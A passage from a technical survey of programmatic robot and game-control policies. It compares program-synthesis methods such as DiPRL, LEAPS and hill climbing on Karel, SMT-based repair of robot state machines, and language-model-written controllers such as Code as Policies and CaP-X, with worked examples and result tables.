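| Arm pushing a puck | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ant, random goal | 3.80 | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Ant, cross maze | 6.65 | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

DiPRL comes closest to the goal on all four tasks. With three runs per method, the exact gaps are uncertain, especially on the random-goal task, where results varied a lot. In the maze, the relaxed tree earned more reward than DiPRL's program (363 against 220) but stopped farther from the goal.

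Qiu and Zhu reported that their extracted programs performed as well as the tree. In their maze experiment, the Ant finished at a tenth of its starting distance. If the goals are in the same places in both sets of experiments, a final distance of 4.43 units is over a third of the starting distance. The hard thresholds probably explain part of the difference, although the experiments may differ in other ways. A user of Qiu and Zhu's method may therefore have to choose between a program that performs well and one whose "if" statements run only one branch at a time.

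### Loops and memory

The grammar has no loops, but the program runs again at every time step, so it can still repeat an action. Qiu and Zhu tested such a program on driving out of a tight parking space, a task for which Inala and colleagues had learned state machines. The program succeeded in every test, while a network succeeded in 82.6 percent. On a quadcopter course twice as long as the one in training, the program succeeded in 85.6 percent of tests and the network in 69.6 percent.

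This works as long as the current observation is enough to determine the next action. Like a behavior tree without memory, these programs can't store whether the robot was already charging. Qiu and Zhu's language does allow PID controllers, which add up a few recent readings but leave out anything older. *DiPRL* acknowledges that on long tasks that need loops or conditions about time, the method may produce a readable program that performs poorly. The paper also describes a later extension that replaces the linear conditions with recurrent networks, which can store past information but aren't readable by people.

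For longer tasks, Qiu and Zhu add a planner. An expert describes the maze as a coarse grid and specifies what each walking skill does on it, and a solver finds a route. The method then trains a separate program for each stage of the route. In a task where the Ant has to push a block out of its way, the method succeeded 94 percent of the time, about twice as often as two other hierarchical methods.

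### Reading a weighted sum

The shortest program in *DiPRL* balances the pole in CartPole and gets the maximum score of 500:

```
if  −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·(angular velocity) > 0   then  left   else  right
```

It is shorter than most of the method's results. The final CartPole programs in the three test runs had an average depth of 4.67.

Suppose the cart stands still in the middle and the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right. The sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the program pushes the cart to the right, back under the pole. If the pole leans equally far to the left, the sum is 0.17, so the program pushes left.

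The other terms are harder to interpret. The minus sign before the velocity means that a cart rolling to the right is pushed further right. The cart has to get ahead of the pole so that the pole leans left, and only then can the cart slow down without dropping it. The sizes of the coefficients can also mislead. The angle has the largest coefficient, but the game ends when the pole leans by more than 12 degrees, and a pole swinging at just 0.6 radians per second changes the sum as much as one leaning at that limit.

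*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which applies similar programs to scheduling, treats linear conditions as interpretable because their coefficients make it easy to see which features matter. But it acknowledges that people find large programs hard to understand, and it limits program depth to 4. Even a shallow program can be hard to understand if it contains many numbers. The standard half-cheetah has 17 sensor readings and six motors, so a single branch without ready-made skills can contain 108 numbers.

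The conditions in the maze program use only six features, but these overlap. They include the Ant's two coordinates, its distance from the start and an angle computed from the coordinates. One step to the side changes several terms at once, so a coordinate's coefficient alone doesn't show how the step will affect a condition. Qiu and Zhu explain this program mainly with colored maps of where in the maze each branch is active. One could draw similar maps of a neural network's output.

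## Searching for programs directly from reward or demonstrations

The gradient methods work only for languages whose programs have a smooth version, which in practice has meant nested conditionals without loops. Researchers who want loops usually search instead, trying out programs, measuring the reward and keeping the best ones.

Much of this work uses Karel, a simulated robot on a grid that began as a tool for teaching programming. Karel can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. It senses whether the squares ahead and to either side are free and whether there is a marker on its own square. The language has "if", "while" and "repeat" but no variables. This program puts a marker on every square of an empty 8-by-8 grid:

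```
while no marker here:
    put marker
    move
    move
    while marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

The program resumes where it left off after each action, so Karel can react differently to the same observation at different points in the program. Each line is easy to read, but it isn't obvious from the code that Karel will visit all 64 squares.

### LEAPS

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* introduced LEAPS, a method that searches over lists of 256 numbers, called latent vectors, instead of program text. An encoder network converts a program into a latent vector, and a decoder network converts any latent vector into a program. If nearby vectors produce programs that behave alike, the search can improve a program in small steps.

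The training data are 50,000 random programs with an average length of 18 symbols, generated without any task in mind. Training has three aims:

1. The decoder should reproduce the original program's text.
2. The decoded program should behave like the original. The measure is the number of actions the two runs share before they first differ, divided by the length of the longer run. If one program does "move, move, turn left, move" and the other "move, move, turn right", the similarity is 2/4.
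3. Another network should be able to predict the program's actions from its vector. LEAPS uses this network only during training.

The last two aims are there because different texts can behave identically, as "repeat 2: move" and "move, move" do.

For each new task, LEAPS then searches the vectors by the cross-entropy method:

1. Pick a random vector as the center.
2. Add random noise to it many times to get a population of vectors.
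3. Decode each vector, run the program and record its reward.
4. Make the average of the best vectors the new center, and return to step 2 until the reward stops improving.

LEAPS scored the maximum of 1 on two of its six tasks, climbing stairs and finding a marker in a small maze. It scored 0.81 on adding a second marker wherever there was one, 0.45 on marking the four corners, 0.45 on collecting a marker from every square, and 0.18 on cleaning up a house with many rooms. A neural network that saw the whole grid beat LEAPS only on collecting markers, where it scored 0.90. The program for that task is longer and more complex than most of the random programs LEAPS trained on.

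The programs for the stairs and maze tasks still scored 1 on 100-by-100 grids. The score of a network with the same sensors as Karel fell from 1 to 0.04 in the larger maze. The stairs task is a less useful comparison because that network had scored only 0.13 on the small grid.

### Joining programs for longer tasks

LEAPS has difficulty producing programs more complex than its training examples. Guan-Ting Liu and colleagues (2023) extended it with HPRL, which composes several programs from the learned space into a longer one. *Program Machine Policy* and *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (HIPO; Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keep the programs separate and train a neural network to choose which one runs next.

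Both methods need a set of programs that differ from one another and work well in sequence. They find the programs one at a time with the cross-entropy method, but change the score:

```
score  =  (average reward in random sequences with the programs already chosen)
          × σ( −similarity to the closest program already chosen )
```

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two latent vectors, and σ is the sigmoid function. An exact copy of an earlier program has a similarity of 1 and a multiplier of 0.27, while an unrelated program has a similarity of 0 and a multiplier of 0.5. A copy therefore needs almost twice the reward to get the same score.

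Reinforcement learning then trains the network that switches between programs. Each program runs until it ends or reaches a limit of about 200 steps. In one long task, Karel has to pick up nearly 400 markers, compared with 36 in the original version. Both papers report better results on long tasks than earlier programmatic methods and neural networks. A person can read each program but not the network that chooses among them, so both methods extract a state machine from the network after training.

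### Searching the text instead

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, tested whether the learned space helps at all. They searched program text with hill climbing, which is about as simple as a search method can be:

1. Generate a random program.
2. Make 250 variants of it. For each, delete a random part and regrow it with randomly chosen grammar rules.
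3. If a variant earns more reward than the current program, switch to it and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, start again from a new random program, until the search has evaluated a million programs.

*Evaluating Search Spaces for Programmatic Policies in POMDPs* (Carvalho, 2024) gives an example of a program variant. Starting from "while the front is clear: if there is a marker: move", deleting the inner "if" and generating new code in its place might give "while the front is clear: move, put marker".

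Hill climbing, HPRL and HIPO each scored 1 on all six LEAPS tasks. The table shows four harder tasks. In DoorKey, Karel picks up a marker to open a door, then has to reach a goal in the next room. In OneStroke it has to visit every square without repeating one, in Seeder it puts a marker on every square, and in Snake it collects markers without running into its own growing tail. The figures for the network and HIPO come from Lin and colleagues, and the others come from Carvalho and colleagues.

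| Task | Network | LEAPS | HPRL | HIPO | Beam search in the learned space | Hill climbing on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing beats LEAPS and HPRL on all four tasks. HIPO does better than hill climbing on DoorKey but worse on the rest. Carvalho and colleagues tried beam search in LEAPS's own space, keeping the best 16 vectors separate instead of averaging them. This also solved all six easier tasks, so part of LEAPS's weakness lay in how it searched, probably because the average of two good vectors can decode into a bad program.

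Similar behavior among neighboring programs doesn't explain the difference in scores between hill climbing on program text and searching the learned space. Carvalho and colleagues changed 1,000 random programs up to ten times in each space and measured how similar the behavior remained. It remained about equally similar in both, although LEAPS had trained its space so that neighboring programs would behave alike, and program text requires no training. With very small steps, behavior stayed more similar in the learned space, but the decoder also returned the original program more often.

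The searches differ in how often they get stuck at a local maximum, a program with no better neighbor. Carvalho and colleagues started hill climbing from 10,000 random programs in each space and counted how often it reached a given reward. Searching program text was at least as successful on every task and often much more so.

In DoorKey, for example, picking up the marker earns a reward of 0.5, and the search then has to find a neighboring program that also gets Karel to the goal. None of the 10,000 searches in the learned space got past 0.5. Searches over program text rarely did either, but they did so often enough for a search with many restarts to succeed. The learned space does contain better programs, since Carvalho and colleagues reached 0.72 there by encoding a good program found in the text and searching from it.

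LEAPS's training rewards similar behavior on random grids, which doesn't ensure that programs close to a good one earn more reward on a particular task. Searching the learned space is also slower, because producing a neighbor takes 29 milliseconds, compared with 2 milliseconds for editing text.

Neural networks can still reduce the number of programs a search has to try. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026), Krishnan, Potts and colleagues trained a transformer to build a program one grammar rule at a time, given the reward the program should achieve. The transformer matched or beat LEAPS on five of the six original tasks after trying 28 to 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. These counts exclude the 50,000 programs the transformer trained on. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) proposes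 searching a space that approximates what programs do, instead of one defined by how they are written. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) uses a language model to guide the search.

### A factory schedule

Karel's language contains hardly any numbers, but most robot programs need them for thresholds and gains. *Scheduling That Speaks*, published in May 2026, combines local search with a separate method for tuning numbers. The task is job shop scheduling, where a factory decides which job each machine handles next so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

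The method, ProRL, generates variants of the current program by deleting and regrowing parts. It then keeps each variant's structure fixed and, like the racing search, uses Bayesian optimization to look for the numbers that give the earliest finishing time. The best variant replaces the current program if it gives a shorter schedule.

The programs don't assign jobs themselves but choose among five rules of thumb that factories already use. This is one that ProRL found:

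```
if       1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0    then  most work remaining first
else if  −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0   then  fewest operations remaining first
else                                                                         shortest operation first
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD measures how evenly the load is spread over the machines, and JD and ST do the same for the jobs' remaining time and their shortest remaining operations. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.24 and the factory starts with the job that has the most work left. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.32 and the second is 0.45, so the job with the fewest remaining operations goes first.

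The paper reports that ProRL beats the individual rules and neural schedulers on public benchmarks, even when it can try only 100 schedules in training. On large problems, its schedules are close to or better than those a conventional solver finds in an hour.

### How long an optimal program has to be

These searches limit program length, so they may exclude the best policy. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) study how long a program has to be to describe the shortest route across a map. Each map is a square divided into polygons, and each polygon allows movement only in certain directions, such as right and down. The shortest route is the one with the fewest straight moves.

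Programs in this language are made of loops of the form "follow these rules until you reach edge E". Each rule names the edge the robot is on, the edges it should head for, in order of preference, and which end of each edge it should stay close to.

In one of their examples, the robot starts in a corner and spirals in towards a small target in the middle. The map's coordinates run from 0 to 28. If the robot moves straight across each region, its first lap goes from (0, 0) through (26, 0), (26, 26) and (2, 26) to (2, 2). Each lap brings it two units further in along both axes, so it needs six laps and one more move, or 25 moves in all. The program has only four rules, one for each side of the spiral, which every lap reuses. On a similar map where each lap gained only 0.02 units, the route would take about 2,400 moves, but the program would still need four rules.

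Shabadi and colleagues prove that their language can always express an optimal route if the target is reachable, and they give an upper bound on the program's size. The proof relies on the shortest routes they construct never crossing themselves, which limits how a route can return to the same place. For example, it can move along the same edge of the same region at most twice. A long route on a map with few regions must therefore repeat itself regularly, and a program needs to spell out the repeated part only once. A program for a corridor with a thousand different bends can't be shortened this way, because the route doesn't repeat.

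A program can also be too simple. In another example, the shortest route crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left, so a policy with one action per region cannot follow it. The program needs two loops in sequence to keep track of which crossing it is on.

The theorem covers flat maps where the programmer knows the full layout and every move goes as planned. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a route exists. Karel's tasks also differ from the theorem's setting because one program has to work on many random grids.

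### Conditions from demonstrations and corrections

A physical robot can't try out a million programs, so Jarrett Holtz, Arjun Guha and Joydeep Biswas use examples from a person, first to repair programs and later to write them.

Their repair method (2018) starts from a state machine for a soccer robot that no longer works well, perhaps because the carpet has changed. Someone looks through a recording of the robot, marks a few moments when it was in the wrong state, and gives the right one. Suppose the machine contains this invented transition:

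```
go to ball  →  kick    if  distance < 80  and  |angle| < 0.1
```

A person marks one moment when the robot should have kicked, with the ball straight ahead and 95 millimeters away, and another when it should have kept driving, with the ball 120 millimeters away. The method turns the transition and these corrections into constraints on the thresholds, and an SMT solver searches for new values that satisfy them. Any distance threshold above 95 and up to 120 millimeters satisfies both corrections. If corrections contradict one another, the solver satisfies as many as it can. On real robots, a simple state machine repaired this way outperformed a more complex one that experts had tuned by hand.

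Their synthesis method (2020) also finds the formulas inside the conditions. Each example from a demonstration contains the robot's current action, its observations and the action it should take next. The search combines observations into formulas, compares each formula with a threshold, and uses the solver to find thresholds that fit the examples.

Very many formulas are possible, so the search checks physical units and discards formulas that combine them incorrectly. For example, a program might use the distances to the ball and to an opponent, and the speeds of both. These four quantities form six pairs, but only the two distances or the two speeds can be added together. Dividing the ball's distance by its speed is allowed and gives a time, which the program can compare only with another time.

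Holtz and colleagues' method for synthesizing robot programs needed about a hundredth as many training examples as a comparable neural network. They synthesized soccer programs in simulation, then moved them to real robots and adapted them with a small number of corrections. In 2021 they applied the method to a robot that moves among people and has to choose when to go ahead, stop, follow someone or pass. If new demonstrations don't fit the program's existing conditions, for instance when the robot first encounters a closed door, the method can extend those conditions without rewriting the whole program.

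The solver ensures only that the conditions fit the examples it could satisfy. In the soccer example, thresholds of 96 and 119 millimeters fit both corrections equally well, but they make the robot behave differently when the ball is between those distances.

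## Policy programs written by language models

Hill climbing on Karel programs may evaluate a million candidates because it edits at random and most edits don't help. A language model trained on billions of lines of code generates sensible programs much more often, so some searches need only a few dozen candidates. The model can also write ordinary Python, so designers no longer need a small language to keep the number of candidates manageable.

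Verma and colleagues built their preference for PID controllers into the grammar. Someone using a language model could instead put it in the prompt, as advice that the model may not follow, or supply a PID controller as a primitive. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) searches for programs to control a steel rolling mill. It uses the language model only to generate candidates, and scores them in a simulator.

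### Code as Policies

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) brought the approach to robotics, and the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits it with giving the approach its clearest form. In the prompt, import statements list the available primitives, and a few example instructions, each followed by code, show how to use them. The user's new instruction goes at the end as a comment, and the model writes the code that follows.

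In one example, the user wants the robot to move a red block to the right, five centimeters at a time, while it is to the left of a blue bowl. In lighter notation, the model's program is

```
while  x(red block) < x(blue bowl):
    target = position(red block) + 5 cm to the right
    put red block on target
```

The prompt contained no example of a "while" loop. The program gets the positions from an object detector, and "put" is a ready-made pick-and-place operation.

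The detector runs again on every pass, so the program still works if someone moves the bowl. But the program doesn't limit the number of attempts, so if the gripper keeps missing the block, the robot will try forever. If the block and the bowl are in the same row, the robot may also put the block in the bowl. Someone who reads the program can spot both problems before the robot moves.

The model can write code that calls functions that don't exist yet, such as one that computes the area an object covers in the image. The system finds the missing functions, has the model write them, and repeats this for any missing functions that the new code calls. The model also picks numbers for vague words. When a user asked for the same movement "faster", it raised the speed from 0.1 to 0.2.

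Before running a program, the system rejects code that imports other software or uses Python commands that execute arbitrary text. This protects the computer but doesn't restrict where the arm can go.

### When the model writes the code

Code as Policies writes a program once from an instruction. Some other systems revise a program over many trials and then freeze it, while others keep the language model running as an agent that writes or calls code during every episode. The choice among these approaches determines whether anyone can read the complete policy before the robot moves.

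A program written once may still be incomplete when the robot starts. If an instruction mentions "the left most block", Liang and colleagues' program passes that phrase to a function that has the language model write another small program to find the block. In one of their examples this call is inside a loop, so the robot depends on newly written code on every pass. This may be why sources classify the system differently. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its control flow as fixed during the task, while *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists it among systems whose model reasons during execution.

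In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a language model develops a program for each task over 10 training episodes, and the robot then runs the frozen program, without changes, in all the tests. Ruan, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-Dex*, do the same for robots with two multi-fingered hands, and their finished programs don't call a language model.

Jia and colleagues use an online agent that requests camera images, writes and runs short programs to measure the scene and move the arm, and uses the results to choose its next step. In one run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent then picked it up with a grasp tilted by 15 degrees, set it down again and checked that it stood. The run took 48.6 minutes, 68 percent of which was planning and reasoning. The agent wrote the code for the new grasp after the tube fell, so nobody could have read it before the run.

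Parts of an online system can still be fixed in advance. Jia and colleagues' robot controller enforces limits on workspace and motion regardless of what the agent requests. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), one agent writes a collection of tools in advance, and another chooses which to use next after each result. A person can therefore check the tools before the robot runs, but not the order in which it will use them.

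A program is a fixed policy that someone can read and check in full only if it doesn't call a language model while running. Frozen programs usually meet this condition, and programs written once from an instruction sometimes do. The code an online agent writes can be read in full only after the robot has moved.

### Fitting the constants separately

Language models are better at writing a controller's formulas than at choosing its constants. This can make a search discard a good program just because one gain is wrong. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, therefore let the model propose the structure and leave the numbers to an optimizer:

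```
best policy  =  max over program structures  of  ( max over constants θ  of  total reward )
```

Their method repeats these steps:

1. The prompt gives the model a description of the task and two of the best programs so far, and asks for an improved version. At the start it contains only a trivial program.
2. A script replaces every number in the model's program with a blank.
3. An evolution strategy fills the blanks. It changes the constants at random, simulates the robot, and keeps the change if the reward rises. It does this for 100 rounds.
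4. The program goes into a database with its score. Programs that differ only in their constants count as the same program, so the prompt doesn't show the model two copies of one idea.

The model was a small one with 7 billion parameters, running on two consumer graphics cards. The table compares the rewards of the best programs with and without step 3:

| Task | Model chooses the constants | Optimizer fits the constants |
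|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah, a two-legged runner | 159.1 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1, walking backward | 33.8 | 152.5 |

In the last three tasks, the reward is proportional to speed, and a reward of 252 corresponds to about 2.5 meters per second. Fitting helps most with the four-legged robots, which have 12 joints.

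Bosio and colleagues say their method needs less than a tenth as many search steps to reach a given reward. But a step is one round of programs from the model, and fitting each program takes up to 100 additional rounds of simulation. The fitting adds little time because the simulations run on the CPU while the GPUs generate the next programs. It would add more on a real robot, which can't run a hundred trials in the background.

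The pendulum program is easy to understand. With θ for the angle from upright and ω for the angular velocity, it amounts to

```
if  |θ| > 0.48   then  sign(ω)   else  −9.4·sin θ − 2.7·ω
```

When the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the motor pushes at full strength in the direction of the swing. Closer to the top, the first term pushes the pendulum back towards upright and the second slows it down. The local search described earlier found much the same strategy, but in a form that took some algebra to recognize.

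Other programs contain code that has no effect. The ball-catching program has an "if" that checks whether the magnitude of a difference is greater than −12.071, which is always true because a magnitude can't be negative. This can happen because the optimizer adjusts a threshold like any other number, and nothing keeps it in a meaningful range.

Variable names can mislead too. The cheetah program receives 17 numbers, the first eight of which are positions according to its description. Yet it stores the fourth to sixth numbers in a variable called "vel", for velocity. The language model wrote these names, but they don't affect the reward, so the search doesn't select for accurate ones.

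### Code to Control

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write controllers for video games and simulated robots. For six Atari games, the model writes the whole program, including the constants. Other software turns each screen image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. After the program plays one episode, the model receives the program, a record of the play and the score, and writes a revision. The system repeats this for 20 episodes and keeps the program with the best score.

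In Pong, an early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and often arrived late. The next revision changed the target and the distance at which the paddle stops moving:

```
before:   target = ball.y                   hold still within 8 pixels
after:    target = ball.y + 5 · ball.dy     hold still within 4 pixels
```

Here ball.dy is the ball's vertical movement per time step, and y increases downward. Suppose the ball is at y = 100, moving down 3 pixels per step, and the paddle is at y = 95. The old controller keeps the paddle still because the ball is only 5 pixels away. The new one predicts that the ball will reach 115 and moves the paddle down.

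The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode, out of a possible 21. By then the system had called the model 7 times and used about 25,000 time steps. The program chooses the paddle's direction with two comparisons, far fewer than VIPER's tree uses for the same game. But the +18 is the best single episode of a run rather than an average over many games.

A reader can see that the program still doesn't account for the walls. Just before a bounce, it predicts that the ball will be at a height beyond the edge of the field.

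The prompt contributed to this success. It includes advice to anticipate and a warning that a controller that reacts to objects' current positions will act too late. The model followed that advice in its revision after the record of play showed the paddle arriving late. The objects also have names like "ball" and "player", so the model may well have recognized a game discussed at length in its training data. The experiment doesn't distinguish what the model learned through play from its prior knowledge.

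Most revisions didn't help. Across all games and runs, 72 percent of the 360 episodes scored below the best controller already found in their run, and 28 percent scored more than a quarter lower than the previous episode. All the programs ran without crashing, so the low scores came from bad strategy rather than invalid code. The best controller typically appeared around episode 5 of 20, though in some runs the score was still improving at episode 19.

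One reason may be that the model, unlike hill climbing, always revises the latest program, even if an earlier one was better. Some of the drops may also be due to chance, since each program runs for only one episode before the next revision. A user has to save the best version, because the last one is often worse.

### Refitting after the physics change

A program with separate constants can adapt to new conditions without another call to the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in Flappy Bird, where each flap lifts a falling bird and the player must steer it through gaps between pipes. They tested the best controllers from three runs under eight changes to the game's physics. The controllers survived all 20,000 steps without adjustment under stronger gravity, air drag, a mid-game increase in gravity, and narrower gaps.

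In five cases where a controller failed, fitting only the program's numbers to the new physics and leaving the rest of the program unchanged restored full survival in three cases and improved the other two.

Refitting didn't work when Ahmed and colleagues reversed gravity, and they attribute this to the program's structure. The controller shown in their paper has rules of the form "if the bird is more than 30 pixels below the target, flap". Refitting can change the 30 and move the target, but it can't turn "below" into "above", which the program needs when gravity pulls the bird up and a flap pushes it down. They didn't test whether the language model could write a program that still works when gravity is reversed.

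The same controller has about 70 lines, and three of its "if" statements have no effect. Each checks how fast the bird is moving and then does nothing, which is what the program would do without the check. Someone adjusting the constants by hand could waste time on these lines.

### Features from the model, weights from a search

For ten simulated robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the model writes only part of the controller. It sees 40 examples of what happens after random actions and writes a list of 14 features, which are short formulas that might be useful for control. A search then finds the weights:

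```
action  =  W · φ(observation, t),  limited to the motors' range
```

φ is the list of features, t counts time steps and W is a table of weights with one row per motor. The features for the half-cheetah include its forward speed, its pitch, the sum of the joint angles in its back leg, and a sine wave that can serve as a gait rhythm. The prompt encourages the model to include features it is unsure about, because the search can give them weights close to zero.

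Augmented random search tries small random changes to all the weights and moves the weights in the directions that earn more reward. It first rescales the features to a similar range so that features with large values don't have too much influence. The model writes six lists of features independently, and the system keeps the one that works best after fitting. Unlike in Atari, the model never revises its code in response to the reward.

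The half-cheetah ran 213 meters in 1,000 steps, relying more on its current posture and movement than on the sine waves. Each feature is easy to read, but with 14 features and six motors, the robot's behavior depends on 84 weights that are never included in the model's input.

A robot can score well without walking. The simulated humanoid scored 473, mostly because it earns reward for every time step in which it hasn't fallen. It moved a median of 44 centimeters backward.

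### How much the primitives contribute

Robot arms need more from their primitives than these games do. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how well language models program simulated robots when people supply more or less of the code. They tested 12 models on seven tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each model wrote a program with one of four levels of help:

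| Level | Object positions | Primitives | Examples of their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | exact, from the simulator | high-level | no |
| S2 | estimated from camera images | high-level | no |
| S3 | estimated from camera images | low-level | yes |
| S4 | estimated from camera images | low-level | no |

High-level primitives combine perception, geometry and motion in a few calls. Low-level primitives include a tool that outlines a named object in an image and a solver that computes joint angles for a desired hand position. With the low-level primitives, the model has to write the code that gets from the outline to a grasp.

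The average success rate rose steadily from S4 to S1, as the primitives became higher-level. More code failed to run at the lower levels, but that explains only part of the difference. An impressive result with high-level primitives may therefore owe much to the people who wrote those primitives. But models given low-level primitives wrote some useful behaviors that high-level primitives can't express, such as switching to another way of finding an object when the usual one fails.

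In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the levels in CaP-X change several things at once. Between S2 and S3, for example, the primitives become more basic, but the model also gets examples. The comparison therefore shows that designers' help matters overall, but not exactly how much each kind of help contributes.

Fu and colleagues also wrote programs with the same primitives as the models, and these programs succeeded in 88.5 percent of trials. No model matched this at S4. The comparison favors the humans because they could test and debug their programs, while the models had one attempt.

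Most of the models succeeded much more often when they could read error messages and printed output and then write more code. Adding camera images made the results worse, but adding written descriptions of what had changed in the scene improved them. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level primitives and this kind of feedback than with high-level primitives and a single attempt. But the robot's surroundings don't reset between attempts, so the system is an online agent, with no complete program to check in advance.

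Models can also produce reusable primitives. Fu and colleagues collected functions from successful low-level programs and had a model select the recurring ones, producing a library of nine functions. An agent that combined this library with repeated attempts and several candidate programs per step matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

Another option is to train the model that writes the programs. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its program completed the task. On a real robot arm, the trained model's programs lifted a cube in 84 percent of 25 trials, up from 24 percent before training, and stacked cubes in 76 percent, up from 12 percent.

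The models in CaP-X date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models need less help. Lyu and colleagues gave online agents no separate tools for finding objects or choosing grasps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3 percent of attempts on 25 simulated tasks, while the weakest of the nine systems succeeded in 2.7 percent. Each task used a single fixed scene, so these figures don't show how well the agents handle new arrangements of objects. In *OpenRUA* (2026), agents get only the robot's ordinary software interface and write their own image-processing and motion tools as they work.

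### Synthesized and model-written programs

Some methods fall between program synthesis in a DSL and free-form Python. Ahmed and colleagues describe one, LLM-GS, that has a language model write a policy, translates it into a DSL and improves it by hill climbing. *Code as Agent Harness* mentions another, Code-BT, that turns generated programs into behavior trees. The table compares the more typical cases:

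| | Synthesized DSL programs | Programs written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A small language for one class of tasks, often without loops or variables | Python, with its libraries and calls to perception and motion software |
| Search signal | Reward, a neural network's actions, or examples from a person | An instruction alone, or reward together with records of earlier trials |
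| Typical size | From one conditional with two controllers to trees with thousands of nodes | Under 35 lines in Bosio and colleagues' system, and about 30 to 70 in the game controllers that Ahmed and colleagues print |
| Guarantees | Every candidate obeys the grammar, and solvers can prove limited properties of some programs | None from the language itself; trials cover only the situations that came up, and proofs need additional tools |
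| What remains opaque | Long weighted sums, and any neural networks inside primitives | The inside of the primitives, fitted weights, misleading names, and which parts came from the model's training data |

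## What restricting a robot to a program costs in performance

Programs often perform worse than neural networks on the same task, for three possible reasons, each with a different remedy. The language may contain no program that matches the network, or it may contain one that the search didn't find. Or the primitives and sensors may be too limited for any policy that relies on them, program or not. Several papers also report that programs perform better in new situations, which could justify worse performance in familiar ones.

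### Separating the losses

If every term stands for an average success rate, the total loss is the sum of three differences:

```
primitive loss  =  best policy of any kind             −  best policy with these primitives
language loss   =  best policy with these primitives   −  best program with these primitives
search loss     =  best program with these primitives  −  program the search found
```

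Experiments can't measure the "best" terms directly, but they can narrow them down. Suppose a neural policy puts plates into a rack in 90 percent of trials and a synthesized program does so in 60 percent. Engineers could retrain the network to use only the program's inputs and primitives. If its success rate drops to 80 percent, those restrictions probably account for about 10 points of the 30-point gap. An expert could then write the best program they can in the same language. If that program succeeds in 75 percent of trials, the search accounts for at least 15 points of the gap, and the language lowers the success rate by at most 5 points compared with the retrained network.

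If the expert's program did no better than the synthesized one, either the language or the expert could still be the cause. A proof occasionally helps, as on Shabadi and colleagues' flat maps, where some program always follows a shortest route. A better search can also help. PROPEL's racing programs were faster than directly copied ones in the same language, so part of the distillation gap came from the search rather than the language. Part of the loss from discretization also came from the search, since DiPRL found better programs with hard conditions.

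Primitives, or ready-made routines, can lower performance even when a policy is free to ignore them. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) tested 13 AI models as online agents on 120 simulated tasks. In the basic version, each model commanded the gripper's path itself. Another version added routines for picking up and placing objects. The six weakest models did better with the routines, by up to 17.6 percentage points, but the four strongest did worse, by up to 7.5. The picking routine retries a failed grasp on its own and reports only whether it succeeded, so a strong model cannot see what went wrong and correct it.

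### Slower cars and simpler inputs

In June 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues revisited four papers in which programs had handled new situations better than neural networks: two by Verma and colleagues on racing, the LEAPS paper on Karel, and Inala and colleagues' paper on parking. They asked whether the networks had failed because they were networks or because of how the original researchers had trained them.

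For racing, they suspected that the programs did well on new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks after halving the first term of the reward:

```
0.5·V·cos θ  −  |V·sin θ|  −  V·|d|
```

Suppose the car points straight along the track and d is 0.6. Driving faster then increases the original reward, 0.4·V, but decreases the new one, −0.1·V. The network should therefore learn to slow down wherever it can't stay near the center line.

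The table shows lap times. The results for the programs and original networks come from Verma and colleagues. The numbers in parentheses show how many of the cautious networks that had learned the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
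| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

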